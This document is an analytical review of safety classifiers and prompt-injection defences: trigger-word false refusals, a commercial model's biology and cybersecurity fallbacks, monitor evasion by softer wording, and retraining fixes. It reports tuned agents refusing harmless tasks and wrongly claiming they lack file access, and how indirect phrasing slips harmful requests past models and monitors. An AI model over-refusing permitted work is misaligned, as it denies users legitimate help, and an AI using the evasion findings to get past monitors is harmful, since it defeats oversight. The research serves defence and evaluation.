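*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting one trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50 percent. The figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter, which flagged 9.1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5 percent of harmless prompts with trigger words. But the prompts with trigger words had three each, and the two sets contain different prompts, so the 49.4-point increase combines the effect of the words with any other differences between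 the sets.

A better-matched test removed the trigger words from the same 113 prompts.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | Trigger prompts flagged, words removed | Trigger prompts flagged, words present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 23.8% | 53.9% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 47.7% | 58.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 78.7% | 86.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 86.7% | 87.6% |

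Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so most of its increase came from something else in the prompts. ProtectAI v2's rate fell the most, by 30 points. For Deepset, the difference was a single prompt. These drops are causal evidence that the filters react to the words, if the prompts keep their meaning and still read naturally without them. Li and colleagues also state that inserting a neutral technical term of similar length, as a control, does not raise refusals, but they give no figures for it in their results tables.

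The tuned chat models reacted much less. The test asked them whether a prompt was an injection attempt and counted a wrong "yes" as a refusal, though the models did not actually refuse any prompts. StruQ trains a model to treat marked instructions differently from marked data, while SecAlign trains it to prefer replies that ignore injected instructions. Llama 3 8B flagged 7 percent of the trigger prompts before tuning, 12 percent after StruQ and 16 percent after SecAlign. Mistral 7B flagged 3 percent before tuning, 15 percent after StruQ and none after SecAlign. StruQ also made Mistral flag 11 percent of ordinary prompts, so most of the increase from 3 to 15 percent does not depend on trigger words.

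Li and colleagues compared the same model before and after tuning, which shows that the tuning changed its behaviour. The keyword experiment varied the training data, but Li and colleagues did not, so their comparison cannot identify which regularity in the data caused the change.

The largest effects they found depended on a question's position in the prompt. They put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. After StruQ tuning, Llama failed to answer 6 percent of the first questions from the general knowledge test MMLU and 90 percent of the second ones. But the second question was in a separate field for input data, and StruQ trains models not to follow instructions in such a field, so some of these failures may be the defence working as designed, even though the system prompt asked for both answers. With SecAlign, Mistral failed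 to answer 1 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second ones. This result is harder to explain the same way, because both questions were in the same user instruction.

Detectors that use a model's internal activations may have similar weaknesses. *False Sense of Security* (2026) examines probes, which are small classifiers trained on these activations to recognise malicious inputs. Simple methods that count short word sequences performed about as well as the probes, and controlled experiments indicated that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmfulness.

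### False refusals and broken tool use in agents

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the same kinds of tuning in AI agents, which complete tasks by calling tools. Their tests included 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation. Some used words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass" in a general context, and others used them alongside security terms. The untuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B refused none of them.

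| Tuned model | Refused, general context | Refused, security context |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The StruQ model refused about 70 percent in either context, as a simple trigger-word rule would predict. The SecAlign models mostly reacted when a trigger word appeared together with security vocabulary. For example, they accepted instructions to override a timeout but refused to give guidance on bypassing certificate validation in a development environment. This looks more like sensitivity to a combination of words than to any one token. A cautious reader might also consider the certificate request riskier, although it is a routine task for developers.

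These rates overstate how often the models refuse ordinary documentation, because Li and Zhao selected the 61 texts to expose such failures. Meta SecAlign, a version released by Meta, refused only 0.2 percent of harmless prompts in a larger set. The texts in the two contexts also differ in more than their security terms, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

Trigger words cannot explain the most severe failures in the study. Li and Zhao gave the agents 97 harmless tasks and inserted attack-like phrases only into tool results, so the agents had seen none of these phrases when they chose their first action.

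| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The StruQ models mostly failed by producing malformed actions, and the SecAlign models by refusing. One SecAlign model responded that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools it could use. Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcut learning as well, but the models may have lost some of their ability to use tools during tuning on data with a different format. Llama with StruQ produced an invalid first action 77 percent of the time but still completed 80 percent of the tasks, because the software let it try again.

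## False alarms in deployed systems

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial safety classifier or read its scores, so they have to judge it by the requests it blocks. This is hard because the developer may block some harmless requests on purpose. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users soon found harmless questions that its classifiers blocked, but Anthropic had meant to block many of them.

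### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests triggered a fallback, in which the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

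Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure includes justified fallbacks and is a share of all sessions, many of which had nothing to do with the three subjects, so it is not a false positive rate. The frequency could also vary widely by occupation, from every day for a biologist to never in a year for an accountant.

Complaints began immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes an immunologist who found that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Minton, in *‘There be Dragons’*, describes setting off the safeguard with a prompt that suggested basing a fantasy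 world's dragons on real predators.

Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, reported sessions that fell back to Opus 4.8 even when the only message was "hello!". The classifier was probably reacting to something that came with the account or the session rather than to the greeting, because Famulare saw a fallback at the start of nearly every session, while most users' sessions had none. Famulare ruled out files and tool calls, but a session can carry other text, such as stored memory, so a user who sees only the typed message can easily blame a word that didn't cause the fallback.

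Users can report only the interventions they notice. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development in an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic without telling users, so a false alarm would have looked like an ordinary weak answer. The company made these interventions visible after protests, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

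### A test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an early outside study, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
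| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the prompt format did not cause the blocks. The block rate was 72 percent in the first four subjects and zero in the rest, so the overall rate of 36 percent depends on the choice of subjects.

The test's most striking finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but the evidence for this is weak. Only four of the 30 questions in these two subjects got through, and all four were about virology. If the classifier had let four questions through at random, all four would have been in the same subject about 10 percent of the time. The test also sent each question only once.

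One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, another about the electron transport chain, and a third about how many phases a mixture can have at equilibrium. None contains an alarming word. The computer security questions all passed, although that subject has plenty of alarming vocabulary. A list of dangerous words therefore cannot explain the pattern. The classifier must have responded to the subject, or at least to the vocabulary that usually goes with it.

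These blocks returned an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and one such error can halt a longer automated job. Fallbacks also make the model harder to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### The safety margin

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase.

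According to the same announcement, the company accepts such errors as part of what it calls a safety margin, meaning that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin works much like a lower threshold. If someone rewords a harmful request and its score falls from 0.6 to 0.36, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 now lets it through, but one with a threshold of 0.3 still blocks it.

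With a wider margin, the requests whose verdict can flip on one word look more innocent, but the classifier is no less sensitive to single words. More of the people who see a verdict flip will therefore be asking harmless questions, and the flip may look absurd to them even if the classifier gives each word a reasonable weight.

### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and describes how the company narrowed the block. Staff first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and set out harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, created training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier.

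In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), and the safety margin still catches some harmless requests. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

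The August announcement applies the 85 percent figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the announcement's description is exact and the new classifier still stops everything it should, then at least 85 percent of the original fallbacks were for requests that the new rules allow. The later description doesn't support this conclusion, because it leaves out the fallbacks that the company still wants.

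Neither announcement gives the share of harmful biology requests that the new classifier misses. The August one says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful ends). The fall in fallbacks doesn't measure this share either. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for dangerous requests, and the new one causes 1,500 if it still catches all 10. The reduction is then 85.0 percent, and it would be 85.1 percent if the new classifier missed all 10 and everything else stayed the same.

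Anthropic published a result of this kind for cybersecurity at launch. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards. A comparable test of the old and new biology classifiers would show whether the revision made the system more accurate or just more permissive.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change to cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been for finding vulnerabilities, the new rule alone would account for two thirds of the drop. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system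 card that the model's cybersecurity classifiers have fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

### A broad policy or a reliance on words?

A classifier would block "What is protein?" if it reacted to biological words, but also if it correctly enforced a policy of blocking nearly all biology. The complaints and the exam questions therefore cannot show that the classifier misread anything. Under the policy in force in June, it was arguably correct to block the giraffe question and wrong to let the four virology questions through.

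Paired requests could separate the two explanations. The table shows what each predicts for two simple pairs.

| Pair of requests | Broad policy, well applied | Reliance on biological words |
|---|---|---|
| "How does a cell divide?" and "How do I divide a cell in a spreadsheet?" | Only the first is stopped | Both are stopped |
| A question about protein, and the same question in everyday words | Both are stopped | Only the first is stopped |

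None of the published reports includes such pairs. Users can create rough ones themselves, since Anthropic lets them turn off automatic switching, edit a blocked message and try again. But people who edit a message to get it through often change what it asks, and they rarely resend the original to check whether it would be blocked again. The "What is protein?" case doesn't provide a pair either, since the wording stayed the same. The outcome changed, perhaps because Anthropic had adjusted the classifier in the meantime.

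The two explanations can also both be true. When nearly all biology was off limits, biological vocabulary was excellent evidence that a request broke the rules, so training put little pressure on the classifier to learn anything subtler. The August rules made vocabulary less reliable, because "mRNA" can appear in both homework and restricted research. A classifier that had learned only to spot biological words could not have applied the new rules. But a classifier could still rely on vocabulary if it learned which words are typical of textbooks and which are typical of laboratory work.

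The same ambiguity arises with other companies' filters. In *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a filter on Gemini 3 Flash flagged "monkey" and "hairless ape" as harassment or hate speech, although the words suited the character the user had asked the model to play. The user blames the filter for ignoring context, but a deliberate rule against such language, even in role play, would have had the same effect.

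### Do classifiers stop what the chat model would have answered?

A provider accepts false alarms in return for protection, but a classifier adds protection only when it stops a harmful request that the chat model would have answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often this happens. The study used 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models wrote the new versions and checked that they kept the original aim, and two people confirmed this for a sample.

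Karne sent every version to Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when worded bluntly but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so most of the softer versions were not simply milder requests.

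The study then tested seven monitors: four guard models that read the text and three probes that read Gemma's internal activations. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows the results for the indirect versions. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of each monitor's catches that Gemma would have answered.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Share of catches Gemma would have answered |
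|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 34% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% | 49% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 26% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 29% |

The study's title is accurate for all seven monitors, though only barely for gpt-oss-safeguard. But the last column depends heavily on how often the chat model refuses. Gemma answered only 11 percent of the direct versions, so even a perfect monitor would mostly have caught requests that Gemma refused. The gap between the first two columns is better evidence of a shared weakness.

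Catches in the first column can also be useful, because the model may not refuse those requests every time. A model that complies with a request 5 percent of the time will refuse all eight attempts in 66 percent of tests. If many users send such a request, a monitor that stops it would prevent some harmful answers.

### A cue that both systems share

Karne attributes the gap to explicitness, meaning how directly a request states its aim. Softer wording lowered the internal measure of harmfulness in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard. Explicitness is a surface cue, like the ones behind single-token effects, but it usually depends on several words at once.

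To test whether bluntness affects verdicts directly, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations while it read indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding half the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt versions raised the share of requests it flagged from 26 to 91 percent. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. When Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests, the share still rose to 70 percent. Bluntness therefore seems to push this guard towards "unsafe" even without harmful content, although the experiment covers only one guard.

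A guard that sees only the question should arguably score the indirect versions lower, because a vague question is more likely to come from someone with an innocent purpose. But that does not make the answers safe, since harmful instructions are just as useful to a malicious reader who asked vaguely.

The shared cue weakens the combination of a chat model and a classifier. The share of harmful requests that get past both is:

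P(answered) × P(missed, given answered)

Gemma answered 52.6 percent of the indirect requests. The linear probe missed 57 percent of all indirect requests but 79 percent of the ones Gemma answered, so about 42 percent got past both. If their errors were independent, 30 percent would have. Adding the probe therefore reduces the share of requests that get through by about 11 percentage points, roughly half the reduction that independent errors would give.

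Adding a second monitor did not solve the problem. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. The best pair, which raised an alarm if either monitor did, missed 108 but also flagged 1.8 percent of ordinary prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to give the same false alarm rate, only eight more than the pair.

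The monitors shared many of their misses, but their false alarms overlapped much less. If two monitors each flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts and together flag 1.8 percent, only about 0.2 percent of prompts trigger both. Using both monitors therefore nearly doubles the false alarm rate.

Another way to combine monitors is to let the second one overrule the first. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this arrangement in the cybersecurity safeguards of Opus 5, where a probe reads the model's activations on every request and sends suspicious requests to a second model for review. The second model can clear false alarms, but it never receives the requests that the probe doesn't flag. If the probe reacts to explicitness as Karne's did, the second model can't correct the resulting misses.

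Widening the safety margin just by lowering the threshold helps only partly. When Karne allowed the four guard models to flag 10 percent of ordinary prompts, they still let through more than a third of the 344 requests. Blocking a whole subject may work better, because softer wording usually leaves a request's subject recognisable. This is a point in favour of Anthropic's original biology policy, despite its many false alarms, though Karne tested neither Fable 5's classifiers nor any subject-wide block.

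## Trials of fixes for safety classifiers

Blocking a whole subject compensates for a classifier that depends too much on wording, but it causes many false alarms. Researchers have also tried to reduce this dependence by retraining classifiers, switching off parts of them, or having them reason before classifying text.

### When does a fix generalise?

A fix generalises if it still works on words, writing styles and datasets that its developers did not use to build it. The repaired classifier must also miss no more harmful texts and flag no more harmless ones than before. A low flip rate alone is little evidence that a fix works, because a classifier that gives every text the same label has a flip rate of zero.

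Weng and colleagues relaxed the policy as well as rewording it to check that the judge was applying it, since a judge that ignored the policy would give the same verdicts after either change. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier is hard to assess by this standard because the company did not publish the share of harmful requests the classifier misses.

### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos retrained the six guards whose flip rates they had measured, using paraphrases and no human labels. As in the flip test, a language model paraphrases each response and filters the results. The guard scores every version (higher means safer), and the software computes one shared target, p̂, for the whole set. Training then adjusts a small number of added weights to bring each score p_i closer to the target, by minimising the average distance:

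L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

If three paraphrases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the target is 0.7, the loss is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

This formula does not depend on whether the response is harmful. A guard that gave every text the same score would have a loss of zero, so the choice of target matters a great deal. The average score, which is the obvious choice, can push the guard towards the wrong verdict. If five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is 0.52, so training would push all five towards a verdict of "safe", although the guard had labelled three of them unsafe.

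Training on the average gave the lowest flip rates in the ambiguous band, but some guards no longer gave any response a confidently unsafe score. Accuracy also fell slightly on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human safety labels. Using the median lowered accuracy too.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. They convert the scores to log-odds and check for a long tail. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 in the example. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. The rule is not always cautious, because the target moves towards "safe" when most paraphrases disguise the harm and only one or two reveal it.

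The table shows each guard before and after training with this target. The last two columns split the responses at the threshold of 0.5 instead of into bands.

| Guard model | Average flip rate over three bands | Accuracy, BeaverTails | Flipped, labelled unsafe | Flipped, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7% | 72.5 → 74.5% | 59.1 → 50.0% | 0.5 → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2% | 68.7 → 72.0% | 79.5 → 36.8% | 1.3 → 2.9% |
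| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1% | 80.8 → 82.9% | 79.7 → 65.3% | 1.5 → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2% | 79.9 → 79.8% | 67.4 → 46.8% | 4.3 → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7% | 47.7 → 49.1% | 59.4 → 35.7% | 1.1 → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5% | 48.0 → 49.1% | 63.6 → 33.8% | 0.8 → 3.6% |

The average flip rate over the bands fell from 36.1 to 14.9 percent, and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. But temperature scaling, which changes no verdicts, lowered the same average to 21.1 percent. In the last two columns, which are more reliable, flips among responses labelled unsafe fell in all six guards, while flips among responses labelled safe rose in five.

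Averaged over the guards, training lowered the share of unsafe labels that flipped to safe by 23 points and raised the share of safe labels that flipped to unsafe by 1 point. Together, these changes increase the total number of flips if less than about 4 percent of responses are labelled unsafe. The actual share was probably close to that, since the guards apparently labelled few responses unsafe before training, so training may have left the total about the same or even raised it. It still made harmful responses harder to disguise, which may matter more to an operator.

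The gain in accuracy is also ambiguous. Pinneri and Louizos argue that it reflects a change in what the guards learned, because temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy. But a stricter threshold can, and they did not compare their training with one. Their training target leans towards "unsafe", which could itself raise accuracy on the BeaverTails test split, where about 57 percent of the responses are harmful. ShieldGemma's accuracy remained below the 57 percent it would have scored by labelling every response unsafe.

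### Do the gains carry over to new styles?

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on styles that were not in the training paraphrases: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. The results are mixed, although they conclude that the gains generalise.

| Guard model | Unsafe band | Ambiguous band | Safe band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0% | 84.2 → 74.6% | 6.5 → 10.0% |
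| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 → 27.3% | 91.3 → 82.3% | 13.3 → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 16.7% | 68.9 → 72.0% | 18.9 → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3 → 16.7% | 88.1 → 78.4% | 49.4 → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2% | 84.4 → 56.0% | 9.7 → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0% | 90.7 → 56.3% | 11.5 → 10.2% |

Flip rates fell in 14 of the 18 cells. Three of the four increases were in the safe band, which held most of the responses in the main test. For both Llama Guard models and the larger Granite model, a confidently safe response became more likely to be flagged in at least one odd style. The smaller Granite model and both ShieldGemma models improved in every band.

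All of these responses came from ToxiGen prompts, so the test covers new styles but not a new dataset. BeaverTails is a new dataset, but it was used to measure only accuracy, not flip rates.

Errors in the paraphrases can also make a guard's labels consistent but wrong. Training lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's score for "Prevent any unauthorized access" from 0.90 to 0.44, closer to its new score of 0.12 for "Don't let anyone in". The guard now labels both sentences unsafe, although the second is ordinary security advice.

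### Subtracting the influence of keywords

Consistency training never identifies the words that mislead a guard. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for these words in the training data and then tried to cancel their effect. They measured the association between a word w and a label y with local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

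The logarithm measures how much the word raises the chance of the label, and the factor in front gives more weight to common combinations of word and label. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. A word that appears in 2 percent of prompts, 90 percent of them harmful, scores 0.018 × ln 1.8 = 0.011. A word that appears in 0.01 percent of prompts scores 0.00007, even if all those prompts are harmful.

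The measure therefore picks out common words more readily than rare, alarming ones. In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts were typically questions and harmful ones instructions to write something.

Tasawong and colleagues then tested two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard, on strings of randomly chosen harm-associated words. Both guards generally flagged these strings more often than strings of random words, and flagged longer ones more often. Because the strings have no clear meaning, the results reveal a bias but don't show how much it matters in a normal sentence.

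In the opposite test, up to 100 safe-associated words were added to each of 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then missed 135 of the prompts and WildGuard missed 20. Judging by their recall on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 40 and 5 without the additions. The added words therefore changed about 14 percent of NemoGuard's verdicts and 2 percent of WildGuard's, a weak effect per word.

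The researchers also compared WildGuard's performance on six benchmarks with how much the words in each benchmark's safe prompts differed from those in WildGuard's training data. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard flags.

| Dataset | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harm-associated words in safe prompts | Precision | Recall |
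|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, whose safe prompts use words most like those in the training data. It was much lower on four of the other five benchmarks. The exception was WildGuardTest, where precision was 92.6 percent despite a clear shift in keywords. WildGuardTest belongs to the same collection as the training data, so it may resemble that data in other ways. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in their share of harmful prompts, which affects precision directly.

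XSTest also provides evidence against a simple keyword explanation. Safe-associated words made up 36.2 percent of its harmful prompts, a larger share than in its safe ones. A guard that only counted these words would have let most of the harmful prompts through, but WildGuard caught 91.5 percent of the harmful prompts.

To reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the keywords but removes most of the sentence's meaning. They scored the shuffled prompt and subtracted part of the result from the original score:

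f_new(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw output, λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2 to 75.0 percent but lowered recall from 93.6 to 86.3 percent, which more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed. Correcting for safe-associated words instead raised recall to 95.0 percent and lowered precision to 65.1 percent.

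Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard must learn to use the intended features as well as rely less on shortcuts. Subtraction removes the correct verdicts that keywords produced along with the wrong ones, without giving the guard another way to reach the correct ones. It probably also removes some legitimate evidence, since readers can often guess the purpose of a short request even when its words are out of order.

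### Switching off a few components

The masking method in *When Refusal Looks Safe* is more selective. It targets cases where a refusal phrase makes a guard label a harmful response "unharmful". The method adds a switch to every attention head and every feed-forward neuron in the guard, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

They then trained the switches on two opposite settings of the same guard. With setting M, the guard had to reproduce its original correct verdicts. With the reverse setting, 1 − M, it had to reproduce the mistakes caused by refusal phrases. A third term in the loss kept the number of components assigned to the mistakes small:

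L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_mistakes(1 − M) + 10 · L_size

The training data consisted of up to 300 mistakes and 150 ordinary examples, half of them genuine refusals. Afterwards, the researchers permanently disabled the components assigned to the mistakes. The table shows the results on WildGuardTest. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, which together determine the number of false positives.

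| Guard model | Components disabled | Newly missed, refusal phrases | Harmful responses caught, no phrase | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.6% | 37.7 → 2.9% | 67.4 → 72.0% | 2.1 → 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 2.7% | 21.7 → 11.7% | 74.1 → 76.6% | 3.0 → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 4.3% | 16.0 → 8.5% | 75.5 → 78.0% | 3.0 → 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1 → 0.4% | 64.2 → 77.3% | 5.6 → 11.9% |
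| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4 → 0.4% | 62.4 → 77.3% | 2.6 → 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9 → 0.4% | 76.6 → 73.4% | 4.8 → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.7% | 6.0 → 0.0% | 81.2 → 82.3% | 4.9 → 5.1% |

On average, the share of newly missed responses fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The researchers report that the guards broadly maintained their ordinary performance, and the average F1 score fell by only 0.3 points. But all seven guards flagged more harmless responses, and both Llama Guard models flagged more than twice as many. Part of their improvement may come from a greater tendency to label any response harmful. This explanation is much less likely for WildGuard, because its false positives rose by only 1.2 points while its failures fell by 35.

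The repair transferred well to other positions and datasets. The training used phrases at the start of a response, but failures also fell from 7.7 to 2.3 percent with the phrase in the middle and from 12.2 to 2.8 percent with the phrase at the end. Failures fell from about 20 to 4 percent on the Aegis2 test set and from 17 to 4 percent on BeaverTails. But these tests used the same three refusal phrases as the training, so it is unknown whether the repair works on new phrases. Developers also have to know about a shortcut before they can collect the mistakes this method needs.

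One variant shows why recall matters. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, failures at the start of a response fell to zero. But the guard then caught only 30 percent of harmful responses even without a refusal phrase, so there were far fewer correct verdicts that a phrase could overturn.

### Putting every style under both labels

Karne changed the training data instead, to make Qwen3Guard less sensitive to how bluntly a request is worded. Karne put 450 of the harmful requests in the training set, each in all three wordings, and kept the other 197 for testing. After every training run, Karne reset the threshold to give the same 1 percent false alarm rate, so recall could not improve simply because the model flagged more of everything.

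The first results column below covers the indirect test requests that the chat model Gemma answered, and the last covers 24 sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | Flagged, harmless indirect prompts | Flagged, harmless XSTest prompts | Recall, 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
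| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harmless requests with harm words and a drift penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful requests came in indirect versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as evidence of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely removed this error. Karne argues that a classifier uses a style as a shortcut to the label when that style appears under only one label.

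Training the guard on the OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests, reduced false alarms on XSTest by only one point and wiped out the gain on the 24 other sets. Karne suggests that the guard learned to discount the prompts' indirect style, which many disguised harmful requests share. Without the rewritten requests to counteract this effect, the OR-Bench prompts reduced recall on answered requests to 4 percent.

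The version in the last row includes harmless requests that contain harm words, again in three wordings. It also penalises the guard for changing its verdict probabilities on harmless text. This version halved false alarms on XSTest, but recall on requests that use persuasion fell from 36 to 23 percent.

This trial achieved its aim better than the others did, because recall improved on unseen requests and on other datasets at a fixed false alarm rate. Karne reports that the results also hold for Llama Guard 3. But sensitivity to single words probably got worse. The original guard flagged 0.4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, while even the best retrained version flagged 4.8 percent. Training on more harmful text had made the guard more likely to flag prompts containing words associated with harm, and 450 harmless counterexamples only partly corrected this.

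The SecAlign models that Li and Zhao tested had a similar problem. They often refused inputs that combined trigger words with security terms, even though their preference training included harmless security documentation labelled as safe to reduce false alarms.

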